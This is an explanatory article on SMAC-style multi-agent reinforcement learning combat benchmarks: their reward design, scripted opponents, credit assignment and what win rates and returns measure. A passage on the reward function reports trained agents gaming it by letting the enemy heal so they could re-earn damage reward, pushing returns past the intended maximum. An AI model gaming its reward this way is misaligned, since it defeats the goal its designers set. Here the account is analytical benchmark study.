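# SMAC-style combat benchmarks for competing teams in multi-agent reinforcement learning: how they are designed and what their scores can show

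## Teams, rewards and opponents: the concepts behind a combat benchmark

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents in one environment, where each agent's results depend on what the others do. Researchers compare MARL algorithms on shared test problems, called benchmarks, and since 2019 many have used small simulated battles. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) set the pattern with a benchmark called SMAC, in which a separate learning agent controls each unit on one side of a battle in the strategy game StarCraft II. The other side is a scripted opponent, which follows hand-written rules and does not learn.

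Later benchmarks changed the armies, the rewards and the enemy, and some put learning agents on both sides. Nearly all report a win rate or a rating, but these scores are hard to compare because the same trained team can rank first against one enemy and last against another.

### One time step of a small battle

A scenario defines the units on each side of a battle, where they start, the terrain and the time limit. SMAC's 3m scenario is symmetric because both sides have the same units, three marines (infantry that shoot from a distance). In an asymmetric scenario, the two armies differ. In 3m, a marine has 45 hit points, each of its shots removes 6, and the battle lasts at most 100 time steps (Leroy, Pisane and Ernst, 2022, *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game*).

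At the start of each time step, a marine observes the distance, position and health of every living unit within its sight range, which SMAC sets at 9 map units. Units outside this range appear as zeros, so the agent cannot tell a distant teammate from a dead one.

Then all agents choose at once. A marine has eight actions: do nothing, move in one of four directions, or attack one of three enemies. An action mask, the list of actions legal at that moment, excludes attacks on enemies beyond the shooting range of 6. An agent can therefore see an enemy 8 units away but has to move closer before it can attack.

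Next the simulator carries out the orders. In SMAClite, a lightweight copy of SMAC, each decision covers eight game steps of a sixteenth of a second, so each order stays in effect for half a second of game time (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023).

The last concept is the reward, which is the same for every agent on the team. SMAC's default is a shaped reward, which also rewards progress towards winning. According to Michalski and colleagues, the team earns 1 point for each hit point removed, 10 for each kill and 200 for victory, all scaled so that a perfect battle earns 20. In 3m the raw maximum is 135 + 30 + 200 = 365. Two hits in one step, which remove 12 hit points, earn 12 × 20/365, or about 0.66, while victory alone adds about 11. A team that loses with one enemy marine left on 3 hit points still earns about 8.3 of the 20, so a team can have a respectable reward curve without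 ever winning. A sparse reward avoids this by depending only on the result, +1 or −1, but the agents then get no feedback on their progress until the battle ends.

Focus fire, one of two tactics that come up constantly in this literature, means that several units attack the same enemy until it dies, then move on to the next. Suppose two teams of three marines stand within range of each other and fire in volleys, and eight hits kill a marine. If each marine shoots the one opposite, all six die on the eighth volley. If one team focuses its fire while the other keeps shooting one to one, the focusing team kills an enemy on the third, sixth and ninth volleys and loses only one marine. It wastes two shots, which players call overkill, because the first two enemies each take nine hits.

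Kiting means retreating from an enemy while staying close enough to shoot it, so that the enemy gives chase and does little damage. It suits ranged units facing enemies that must come close to strike. Samvelyan and colleagues built a scenario of three ranged Stalkers against five melee Zealots, which they say can be won only by kiting. In 3m, neither side outranges the other, so kiting helps little.

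### One team's problem and two teams' game

Samvelyan and colleagues model the learners' side of a battle as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), defined by the tuple ⟨S, U, P, r, Z, O, n, γ⟩. S is the set of states, each a full description of the battlefield. U is the set of actions open to one agent, and n is the number of agents, here three. When the agents choose a joint action u in state s, P gives the probability of each next state and r(s,u) is the team reward. The function O gives each agent its observation from the set Z. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Each agent's policy maps its own history of observations and actions to probabilities over its next action, and the team looks for the three policies that together maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards.

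The enemy marines have a place in this model only as scenery. Their positions belong to S and their behaviour is buried in P.

In a partially observable stochastic game, the enemy team chooses its own actions. Each agent still acts on its own observations, but the next state depends on the actions of both teams, and each team has its own reward. In the zero-sum case, r_B = −r_A, so each team loses whatever the other gains.

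| | Dec-POMDP | Two-team zero-sum game |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Team A | Teams A and B, at the same time |
| Reward | One number, r(s,u), for every agent | r_A for team A, and r_B = −r_A for team B |
| Where the enemy's behaviour sits | Inside the transition probabilities P | In team B's own policy |
| What counts as a solution | The joint policy with the highest expected return | A pair of team policies from which neither team gains by changing alone (a Nash equilibrium) |

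Two teams with opposed aims do not automatically have a zero-sum reward. Leroy and colleagues modified SMAC so that both sides could learn, and they paid each team for the damage it dealt. Two teams trading shots therefore both collect reward. Hawili, Altmann and colleagues (2026), in *MARL-BattleGrounds*, define the official reward of their game as +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, with the signs reversed for the other team. That is zero-sum, and a team's expected reward equals its win rate minus its loss rate. (With three or more sides, even a fixed total would not settle who gains from whose loss.)

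The two models meet as soon as one team stops learning. Take the script that Leroy and colleagues wrote for 3m: walk towards the other team's starting point, and shoot the nearest enemy within range. Call this fixed policy π_B. Team A then faces new transition probabilities, which average over whatever B does:

P_new(s′ | s, u_A) = Σ π_B(u_B | s) × P(s′ | s, u_A, u_B), summed over B's joint actions u_B.

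B's decisions are now part of the environment. The three remaining agents share one reward, so the game has become a Dec-POMDP. Before masking, each team has 8³ = 512 joint actions, so each step of the full game has 512² = 262,144 combinations, compared with 512 in the reduced problem. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, proves the equivalent result for a single learner among fixed players. If those players are scripts with memory, for example of the last target they chose, that memory becomes part of the state, and the learner usually cannot observe it.

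The reduction is exact, but it changes team A's problem to finding the best reply to one particular π_B, which may exploit any habit of that script. Part of the original task may also disappear. Leroy and colleagues point out that teams facing their script never have to learn to find the enemy, because the enemy walks to them, while two teams learning from scratch must first learn to cross the map. A fixed enemy also cannot adapt to predictable play, so team A always has a best reply that involves no randomness. Good play in a zero-sum game may require randomizing between actions, as it does in every state of Garrido-Merchán's two-state example.

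The reduction also fails if B learns, because π_B then changes between battles, and P_new changes with it while team A is still learning. Researchers call this non-stationarity. It already arises within a single team, since each marine's teammates are learning too.

### Dividing one reward among three marines

Suppose marines 1 and 2 each hit an enemy while marine 3 wanders off. All three receive a reward of 0.66. Marine 3 can't tell from the reward alone that it contributed nothing, so training may reinforce its wandering. Working out which agent's actions earned the team reward is called the credit assignment problem.

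Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, describe two ways that learning from a shared team reward goes wrong. Agents that learn separately receive spurious rewards caused by teammates they cannot observe. When one central learner controls every agent, a "lazy agent" can appear. In their example, a two-player football team is rewarded for goals. The weaker player's shots have worse results on average, so that player learns to stop shooting and never improves.

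Paying each agent for its own damage looks like the obvious repair. But Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, warn that individual rewards often fail to encourage an agent to sacrifice itself for the team. A marine that draws fire so that the other two can shoot may deal no damage at all. An older idea, the difference reward, compares the actual team reward with the reward the team would have received had one agent taken some default action:

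D = r(s, u) − r(s, u with that agent's action replaced).

If the default action is "do nothing", marine 3 in the example gets 0 and the other two get about 0.33 each. But someone has to choose that default and simulate or estimate the alternative outcome for every agent at every step. The marine drawing fire would still get nothing in that step, because its contribution comes later.

Most of the better-known methods address the problem by using extra information during training. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the learning algorithm may use the full state and all agents' histories, but each trained agent acts only on its own observations. The full state is easy to obtain in a simulator, which tracks every unit's position. Restricting what agents can use during execution means the benchmark still tests teamwork between agents with partial views.

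*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) sorts nine common algorithms by whether and how they use central information. The nine include every method in the list below except DOP. In the list, a Q-value is an estimate of the total future reward that follows an action. An actor-critic method trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and is used only during training.

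- IQL (independent Q-learning): each agent learns Q-values from its own history and treats everyone else as part of the environment.
- VDN (value-decomposition networks): each agent has its own Q-values, and training fits their sum to the team's return. Credit is divided as a by-product.
- QMIX: a mixing network that takes in the full state replaces VDN's plain sum. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, keep its weights non-negative, so that the agents' individually best actions together form the best joint action by the network's estimate.
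- COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients): a central critic compares the value of the action an agent took with the average over the actions it might have taken, holding its teammates' actions fixed. Because the comparison uses estimated future reward, it can credit the marine that draws fire.
- DOP (decomposed off-policy policy gradients): an actor-critic method whose central critic is a weighted sum of per-agent critics, and which can learn from stored past experience.
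- IPPO (independent proximal policy optimisation): each agent has its own actor and critic, and the training rule limits how far a policy moves in one update.
- MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation): IPPO with a critic that uses central information during training.

All seven can train a team in 3m against a script. None of them, by itself, supplies an opponent.

### Scores and opponents

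The win rate is the share of test battles a team wins. Samvelyan and colleagues measure it over 32 battles at a time with exploration switched off, so a single measured win rate of 50% has a standard error of about nine percentage points. They prefer cooperative problems partly because competitive games raise the awkward question of which opponents to evaluate against. By convention, every team in SMAC fights the same scripted opponent, so results are comparable as long as nobody changes the script.

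SMAC's 3s5z scenario, where each side has three Stalkers and five Zealots, shows how much that convention matters. QMIX wins more than 95% of its battles there against SMAC's script. Leroy and colleagues kept the same units but replaced the script with their nearest-enemy rule, which differs mainly in how it picks targets. Win rates against this rule stayed close to zero for most of training. Near the end, they began to rise for teams that had trained against the rule and, with one algorithm, for teams that had trained in a group of learning teams. The training settings were not identical, so the gap does not isolate the effect of changing the script. Still, a score such as "95% on 3s5z" describes a team's results against a particular opponent and is incomplete unless that opponent is named.

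An opponent can also learn instead of following a script. In self-play, a team trains against current or past copies of itself, so its opponent improves at the same pace. Population training extends this to several teams that learn at the same time and play one another. Researchers often mix these types of opponents. Hawili and colleagues, for example, drew 60% of their baselines' training opponents from the current policy, 20% from recent saved copies, and the rest from fixed models and scripts.

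Leroy and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. On each of two maps, they trained 210 teams with three algorithms (QMIX and two relatives), either against the script, in self-play, or in populations of five, with the same amount of experience per team. They then used cross-play, testing separately trained policies against or alongside one another. In 3m, the ranking of the training methods depended on the opponent. Teams trained against the script were on average the best at beating it but the worst against other trained teams, losing more than 60% of games on average to opponents from the other two groups.

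Population training did better than self-play in most of these tests, but its advantage was less clear than the headline result suggests. Teams from the same population varied widely, so someone had to pick the best one, and a population used at least five times as many environment steps as one self-play team. In the 3m scenario, the self-play teams caught up with the population-trained teams late in training, and overtook them with two of the three algorithms.

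Results against a learning opponent can also mislead. Hawili and colleagues describe a case from Google Research Football, a simulated football benchmark, where an agent learned to beat a frozen earlier agent but then played poorly against the game's built-in bot. They also tested cross-play with unfamiliar teammates. When they replaced one member of their strongest team with the same kind of unit trained by a different method, nearly every swap lowered the team's score, because its members had learned to work only with copies of themselves.

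When many teams meet, a table of pairwise win rates soon becomes unreadable, and researchers turn to Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each team gets one number, fitted so that the gap between two numbers predicts who wins:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A team with a 200-point lead is expected to win about 76% of the games that don't end in a draw, and a team with a 400-point lead has odds of ten to one. After each game, a team's rating changes by K × (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and E is the expected result. Leroy and colleagues started every team at 1,000 and set K to 10, so when one team beat another in their first game, the winner moved to 1,005 and the loser to 995.

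A single rating per team, such as Elo, cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and battles with counters and tactics can easily produce one. The rating also depends on which teams are in the pool. When Leroy and colleagues added their script to the 3m tournament, the teams that had trained against it gained Elo without learning anything new.

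## SMAC: fixed armies against a scripted enemy

Samvelyan and colleagues held almost everything in SMAC constant so that research groups could compare their algorithms directly. Within a scenario, the armies, starting positions, terrain, time limit and enemy instructions stay the same from one battle to the next. Under the benchmark's rules, researchers may not change the map files, the observations, the actions or the enemy's difficulty setting.

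SMAC's battles come from StarCraft II but involve only micromanagement, the moment-to-moment control of individual units. A full match also includes macromanagement (gathering resources, constructing buildings and raising armies). Human players also practise micromanagement separately, and some of SMAC's scenarios borrow from StarCraft Master, a set of challenge missions by the game's publisher, Blizzard.

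### Fourteen battles

The 2019 list has 14 scenarios. The 3m battle from the previous section is from an earlier list, but its map still comes with the software. D4MARL's documentation page *StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC)* lists 23 maps in all, with the time limit of each.

Among the units in the table below, Marines, Marauders, Stalkers, Hydralisks and the huge Colossi shoot from a distance. Zealots and the small, fast Zerglings fight at close range. Banelings blow themselves up next to their targets, Medivacs fly and heal, and a Spine Crawler does heavy damage but cannot move.

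| Group | Scenario | Agents' army | Enemy army | Limit (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 2s3z | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | the same | 120 |
| Symmetric | 3s5z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | the same | 150 |
| Symmetric | 1c3s5z | 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | the same | 180 |
| Asymmetric | 5m_vs_6m | 5 Marines | 6 Marines | 70 |
| Asymmetric | 10m_vs_11m | 10 Marines | 11 Marines | 150 |
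| Asymmetric | 27m_vs_30m | 27 Marines | 30 Marines | 180 |
| Asymmetric | 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots | 170 |
| Asymmetric | MMM2 | 1 Medivac, 2 Marauders, 7 Marines | 1 Medivac, 3 Marauders, 8 Marines | 180 |
| Micro-trick | 2s_vs_1sc | 2 Stalkers | 1 Spine Crawler | 300 |
| Micro-trick | 3s_vs_5z | 3 Stalkers | 5 Zealots | 250 |
| Micro-trick | 6h_vs_8z | 6 Hydralisks | 8 Zealots | 150 |
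| Micro-trick | bane_vs_bane | 20 Zerglings, 4 Banelings | the same | 200 |
| Micro-trick | 2c_vs_64zg | 2 Colossi | 64 Zerglings | 400 |
| Micro-trick | corridor | 6 Zealots | 24 Zerglings | 400 |

The symmetric scenarios all mix unit types, and some types are especially effective against others, as Zealots are against Stalkers at close quarters. A good team therefore has to work out which of its units to protect from which enemies. Michalski and colleagues watched a trained team do this on 3s5z in SMAClite, their copy of SMAC. All eight units attacked the enemy Stalkers first, while the team's own Zealots moved to one side to draw fire, which they could absorb better than their Stalkers could.

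In the asymmetric scenarios, the agents are outnumbered by one to three units and would lose an even exchange of fire. They have to choose targets by remaining health and avoid dealing much more damage than each kill requires.

A micro-trick scenario calls for one particular manoeuvre. On corridor, six Zealots should block a narrow passage so that the 24 Zerglings cannot surround them. On 2s_vs_1sc, the two Stalkers should take turns drawing fire from the enemy Spine Crawler. Michalski and colleagues saw one Stalker draw fire until that Stalker was nearly dead, then retreat while the other took the hits. The label refers to the intended solution rather than the armies, so bane_vs_bane counts as a micro-trick scenario although both sides have the same units.

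A battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and a timeout counts as a defeat for the agents. At half a second of game time per step, 5m_vs_6m lasts at most 35 seconds and corridor a little over three minutes. Counting timeouts as defeats avoids draws and keeps the win rate simple, but it also means the enemy can win by surviving until the limit. If three Stalkers kite five Zealots until time runs out without killing them all, the win rate treats the battle the same as one in which the Stalkers died in the first ten seconds.

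### Thirty numbers per marine

In 3m, each agent receives 30 numbers per step. Michalski (2022), in *Starcraft II ”Lite” Environment For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Research*, the master's thesis behind SMAClite, lists them in order:

- four numbers for whether the unit can move north, south, east and west;
- five for each of the three enemies: whether the agent may attack it, its distance, its relative x and y positions, and its health;
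- five for each of the two teammates: a 1 to mark it as visible, then the same distance, positions and health;
- one for the agent's own health.

That makes 4 + 15 + 10 + 1 = 30, and *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same length for 3m. Shields, an extra layer of protection that regenerates after a pause in the fighting, add one number per unit. Armies with several unit types also need a code for the type. SMAC divides every feature by its maximum value. It can also supply the last actions of visible teammates and the terrain at eight surrounding points, but Samvelyan and colleagues left both out of their experiments.

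An agent does not observe its own position on the map or its weapon's cooldown, the time until it can fire again. Both are in the global state, which only the training algorithm may use. For 3m, the global state has 48 numbers: four for each marine on the agents' side (health, cooldown and two coordinates), three for each enemy, and a nine-number code for each agent's last action.

The missing cooldown may explain a result from 2019. Samvelyan and colleagues trained QMIX with and without a recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next. Memory made no difference on 3s5z, but on 3s_vs_5z the agents needed it to learn to kite. A kiting Stalker has to stop and shoot when its weapon is ready, and without memory it has no record of how long ago it last fired.

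Dead and distant units both appear as blanks in an agent's observation, so the agent can't always tell them apart. Suppose both teammates vanish from a marine's observation. The marine should follow them if they have walked ahead, but it should probably run if they have died. The 25 numbers that describe teammates and enemies can be identical in both cases. Memory also helps a little here, since a teammate last seen at the edge of the sight range is more likely to be alive than one last seen nearby with 2 hit points. The problem is smaller in practice because, once the armies meet, most units are within 9 map units of most others.

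Samvelyan and colleagues trained one network to control every unit on the team, and gave it the agent's number as an extra input so that units could behave differently. Because the armies and starting positions are fixed, that number carries a lot of information, and later researchers tested how well a policy could perform given only the number and the time step.

### Seeing at 9, attacking at 6

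Each agent has four moves, a stop action, a "no-op" and one attack per enemy, so the number of actions is 6 plus the number of enemies. That makes 7 on 2s_vs_1sc and 70 on 2c_vs_64zg. Only dead units can choose the no-op, and it is their only option. Medivacs heal teammates instead of attacking enemies. If an agent picks an action that the mask excludes, SMAC stops with an error.

Every type of unit has a sight range of 9 and a shooting range of 6. Samvelyan and colleagues made the sight range longer so that agents would have to use move commands before opening fire. They also wanted to keep the game engine from controlling units on the agents' behalf. If a marine could select a target on the far side of the map, the engine would walk it there and start the fight after a single decision by the agent.

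The three-unit gap may not force much movement, because the enemy marches towards the agents' starting area and will soon give even a team that stands still something to shoot at. The gap matters more for timing. When the enemy is between 9 and 6 units away, agents know that a fight is coming but can't yet shoot, so they can use the time to spread out, form a line or step back.

The same limit of 6 applies to a Zealot, which has to stand next to an enemy to hit it, because the mask depends only on the distance to the target, not on the unit's weapon. A Zealot may therefore choose "attack enemy 4" from a distance of 6, and the engine moves it up to the enemy before it strikes. In SMAClite, as Michalski describes it, a unit with an attack order walks in a straight line until its own weapon can reach, then hits whenever the cooldown allows. For a melee unit, "attack" thus includes a short automatic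 approach, but from beyond 6 the agent has to move the unit closer first. A unit whose weapon reaches further than 6 cannot use the extra range.

None of these limits applies to the enemy units. The engine controls them, with the ranges the game gave them.

### An enemy that follows one order

An idle StarCraft II unit ordinarily fires back automatically when attacked, and it also attacks enemies that come close. Samvelyan and colleagues removed both behaviors from the agents' units by making copies of the units with two settings changed, one for acquiring targets and one for responding to attacks. Enemy units kept the original settings.

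SMAC disables automatic return fire for the agents' units so that agents have to discover tactics themselves. Otherwise, a team that had learned nothing would still fight reasonably well. This also makes symmetric scenarios less even than their name suggests. If an agent's idle marine faces an idle enemy marine, only the enemy will defend itself. Agents also choose new orders only once every half second, while the engine updates enemy units several times in between. A 50% win rate on 3s5z therefore does not show that the agents fight exactly as well as the script, because the agents start with a handicap.

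The enemy also has a handicap, discovered later. Samvelyan and colleagues set the game's built-in AI to level 7, "very difficult". They wrote that, in their experiments, this setting "does significantly impact" how the enemy handles its units, but the sentence begins as a caveat, so a "not" may be missing. Michalski and colleagues thought the enemy looked too simple for a strong AI and ran two tests on MMM2, 2c_vs_64zg and corridor.

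The first test used a fixed random seed and agents that chose random legal actions, and ran the AI player at each of its difficulty levels, including the "cheating" ones. The enemy units behaved identically each time, and the agents' rewards matched to at least ten decimal places. The second test removed the AI player from the game, so no player controlled the enemy units. Neither the units' behaviour nor the rewards changed.

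Michalski and colleagues concluded that the built-in AI never gives an order in SMAC. Instead, a script in each map file gives the enemy units a single instruction, an attack-move, which sends them towards a point near the agents' starting area and has them attack whatever they meet on the way. After that, the units act only on their automatic responses.

This is strong evidence for the three maps. With a fixed seed, even one different order would have changed who shot whom, and the rewards would soon have diverged. The tests leave a small gap. Random agents die quickly and never kite or wall off a passage, so the tests could have missed an AI that reacted only to such tactics. They also did not cover the other 11 maps. But *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) describes the enemy in the same way, as units that move to a fixed location and attack what they encounter, and adds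 that it often fails to pursue agents that run away.

The scripted enemy follows predictable patterns that a team can learn. The script doesn't make wounded Stalkers retreat or coordinate the enemy units' fire. According to Michalski, changes to the map files also make enemy units attack healers first, so a Medivac at the front will attract fire. The trained MMM2 team in SMAClite kept its Medivac behind the other units once it was hurt.

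Michalski's imitation of the attack-move rule shows how such habits can help the agents. He based it on a StarCraft wiki and some guesswork, so the details may differ from the real engine. In his version, a scripted unit drops a target that leaves its range, unless that target has just hit it, and then picks the nearest opponent of the highest priority. A marine that is nearly dead can therefore save itself by stepping back so that a healthier teammate becomes the nearest target. Michalski and colleagues saw trained units use this tactic on 3s5z. It is real teamwork, but it might work much less well against opponents that deliberately finish off weak units.

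### What the reward pays for

Let H be the enemy army's total hit points and shields, and n the number of enemy units. The rewards for damage, kills and victory then add up to at most

M = H + 10n + 200,

and SMAC multiplies every reward by 20/M.

Samvelyan and colleagues describe the damage term as the hit points removed. According to *UneVEn* (2020), a paper on exploration in MARL, the code differs slightly from that description. At each step, SMAC subtracts the enemies' current health and shields from their previous total, adds 10 for each kill, and takes the absolute value of the sum.

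Because the reward uses the absolute value of the change in the enemy's total health, agents can be rewarded for letting enemies heal. Suppose an enemy Medivac restores 4 hit points while the agents remove 12. The enemy's total falls by 8, so the agents receive 8 raw points for 12 points of damage. If the agents hold their fire instead, the total rises by 4, and they receive 4 points rather than −4. They can receive another 4 by removing the same hit points later.

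Michalski and colleagues also noticed the problem but described healing as a negative reward. With the default settings, the reward is an absolute value, so it can't be negative. Enemy healing lowers the reward in a step where the agents do more damage than the enemy recovers, and raises it in a step where they do no damage.

*UneVEn* compares the default with versions that keep the reward's sign. The choice made little difference to VDN and QMIX on most maps, but the signed versions did better on some, possibly because they no longer rewarded agents when the enemy recovered. One of these versions also subtracts reward for damage to the agents' own units. The default has no such penalty, so a team gets as much reward for winning with one survivor as for winning without a loss. Michalski and colleagues saw this effect in SMAClite's version of 3s_vs_5z, where the Stalkers kited carefully at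 first but became careless when few Zealots were left.

SMAClite changed the reward rule so that agents were rewarded for damage but not penalized for healing. Agents trained with MAPPO also exploited this rule. On MMM2 they left the enemy Medivac until last and stopped shooting at wounded enemies so that it could heal them, because they could then earn reward again for removing the restored hit points. Their average return reached 24.63, above the intended maximum of 20.

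The scaling has a larger effect on what agents learn and on what their returns mean. A win is always worth 200 raw points, while the points available for damage and kills grow with the enemy army. A Marine has 45 hit points, so killing one is worth 55 points in total, and against n Marines the win's share of the maximum is 200/(55n + 200).

| Scenario | Enemy Marines | Raw maximum | Win's share | Highest possible return without a win |
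|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 3 | 365 | 55% | just under 9.0 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 6 | 530 | 38% | just under 12.5 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 11 | 805 | 25% | just under 15.0 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 30 | 1,850 | 11% | just under 17.8 |

An average return of 10 in 3m proves that a team wins some of its battles. But Rutherford and colleagues report that a policy that acts at random earns about 10 on 27m_vs_30m. That return equals 925 raw points, about what a team would get for killing 17 of the 30 enemies.

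They attribute the figure to the small share of the reward that depends on winning. The action mask probably contributes too. When all 30 enemies are within range, 30 of a marine's 35 legal actions are attacks, so an agent that picks at random shoots 86% of the time. In 3m, with three attacks among eight legal actions, it would shoot 38% of the time.

Ranking teams by return can even place a team that never wins above one that wins most of its battles. On 27m_vs_30m, a team that kills 29 enemies in every battle and then loses has a return of 29 × 55 × 20/1,850, or about 17.2. A team that wins 60% of its battles and kills ten enemies in each defeat averages about 14.4. This could not happen in 3m, where a team that wins 60% of its battles averages at least 12, more than any losing team can earn.

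This affects training as well as evaluation, since the algorithms maximise return rather than win rate. On a large map, learning to trade units efficiently raises the return substantially, and finishing the fight adds little more. Discounting further reduces the value of the win bonus. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Samvelyan and colleagues used, a bonus 100 steps away counts for only 37% of its value. They mention delayed reward as a difficulty on 3s_vs_5z, where the Stalkers have to kite for at least 100 steps.

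*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that return is a better measure than win rate when the two don't match, because the algorithms' task is to maximise return. On SMACv2, SMAC's successor, which kept the reward design, the paper's new method earned slightly more return than QMIX but won about as often.

That is a reasonable way to compare optimisers on one map. It is less useful for judging combat, and it makes averages across maps almost meaningless, since 10 points can mean a fair number of wins on one map and random play on another. Samvelyan and colleagues themselves named the win rate as the goal. (SMAX, a later environment by Rutherford and colleagues, fixes the win's share at half of the return.)

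### Easy, hard and super-hard in 2019

Samvelyan and colleagues tested four main algorithms on all 14 scenarios, with five training runs each. Each run took 8 to 16 hours on a graphics card of the time. Every 10,000 steps, they paused training for 32 test battles. The table shows the highest median across runs in the last 250,000 steps. This somewhat overstates the algorithms' performance because it picks the best of about 25 noisy measurements.

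The last column shows results for a hand-written baseline that sends the whole team to attack the closest enemy until that enemy dies, then the next closest. The baseline ignores the limits on sight, so it has more information than the learning agents. Its figures are averages over 1,000 battles.

| 2019 group | Scenario | IQL | COMA | VDN | QMIX | Focus-fire baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
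| Easy | 2s_vs_1sc | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Easy | 2s3z | 75 | 43 | 97 | 99 | 90 |
| Easy | 3s5z | 10 | 1 | 84 | 97 | 42 |
| Easy | 1c3s5z | 21 | 31 | 91 | 97 | 81 |
| Easy | 10m_vs_11m | 34 | 7 | 97 | 97 | 12 |
| Hard | 2c_vs_64zg | 7 | 0 | 21 | 58 | 0 |
| Hard | bane_vs_bane | 99 | 64 | 94 | 85 | 43 |
| Hard | 5m_vs_6m | 49 | 1 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Hard | 3s_vs_5z | 45 | 0 | 91 | 87 | 0 |
| Super-hard | 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
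| Super-hard | 6h_vs_8z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Super-hard | 27m_vs_30m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| Super-hard | MMM2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 69 | 0 |
| Super-hard | corridor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

*Win rates in per cent.*

The baseline never won on nine of the maps, and Samvelyan and colleagues took this as a sign that SMAC needs more than naive focus fire. That is clearly true of those nine maps. A Stalker that stands still to shoot the nearest Zealot will die, however well its team agrees on the target. But the failure of one simple rule is little evidence that others would fail, including rules that react to nothing. On the three symmetric maps with Stalkers and Zealots, the baseline beat both IQL and COMA, which suggests that in 2019 some learning algorithms had trouble finding even the obvious tactic.

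The difficulty groups record how these algorithms performed and are a poor guide to how hard the battles are. On bane_vs_bane, a "hard" map, IQL won 99% of the time, while the results of more elaborate methods varied widely between runs. D4MARL now lists that map as easy and two maps rated "easy" in 2019, 3s5z and 10m_vs_11m, as hard. Samvelyan and colleagues suspected that poor exploration held the algorithms back on many of the super-hard maps. If so, an algorithm could improve on those maps by trying more varied actions during training, even if it divided credit among agents no better.

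In *SMAC*, the benchmark's official code repository, the Oxford group WhiRL, which developed the benchmark, warns that results are not always comparable between versions of StarCraft II. WhiRL also tells users of the current software not to compare their results with the published data from the 2019 runs, because changes to the game have made those data outdated.

SMAClite shows how much a change of engine can matter. Michalski and colleagues closely copied SMAC's observations, actions and unit statistics, but attacks in SMAClite land instantly, without the animations that give a unit in StarCraft II time to dodge. Their VDN team scored the maximum return of 20 on SMAClite's 3s5z, but 8.96 on the original SMAC without further training. A barely trained version of the team had scored 3.09 there, so some skill carried over, but the team lost more than half of its return even though the two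 armies were the same.

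## What SMAC scores turned out to measure

In the 2019 experiments, independent Q-learners (IQL) had a median win rate of zero on all five of SMAC's super-hard scenarios. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) trained IPPO, an independent learner with no central critic, on SMAC's 23 maps for up to 10 million steps each. Its lowest median win rate on any map, including the five super-hard ones, was 69.5%, on 27m_vs_30m. On corridor, IPPO won 98.4% of its battles, compared with 1% for the best algorithm of 2019.

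Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, collected results from 75 papers published between 2016 and 2022 and tracked each year's best win rate on the 14 most popular SMAC maps. By 2021, the best win rate was at or near 100% on most of these maps and still 80 to 90% on only a few.

### Near the ceiling

When win rates are this close to 100%, differences between methods come down to single battles. Yu and colleagues tested their teams in 32 battles at a time, so the 96.9% that often appears in their results is 31 wins out of 32. On 3m, MAPPO has 100% and QMIX 96.9%. A team that would win 97% of its battles in the long run has a 38% chance of winning all 32. Yu and colleagues took medians over ten tests and six training runs, which makes the figures more stable but leaves very little room for a better algorithm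 to score higher.

Medians also hide failed runs. On 6h_vs_8z, IPPO's median across six runs is 84.4%, with a standard deviation of 33 points. Five runs near 90% and one at zero would produce about that spread. "Solved" therefore means that a typical training run finds a winning policy, although some runs on the hardest maps still don't.

Researchers still use SMAC, usually alongside something harder, and it now looks more like an entry test for new methods than a way to rank them. Zhao and Xie (2025), in *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested a new credit-assignment method on SMAC and its successor, SMACv2, and reported a larger advantage on the more complex tasks. Wu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *MARPO*, list SMAC, SMACv2 and Google Research Football among their test environments, but show their main learning curves for SMAC-HARD,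 a variant with a less predictable enemy.

Near-maximum scores on SMAC could mean that the algorithms had learned the skills it was built to test, or that many of its battles never required those skills.

### Fighting by the clock

Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) examined that possibility in *SMACv2* before proposing a successor. They began with Dec-POMDPs, the standard model of a cooperative task. If the starting state and the transitions are deterministic, some optimal joint policy needs no observations. Each agent can follow a fixed list of orders, such as walking east at step 1 and attacking enemy 3 at step 12. Such a policy is open-loop, because it depends only on the time step and the agent's number. A closed-loop policy also uses what the agent observes.

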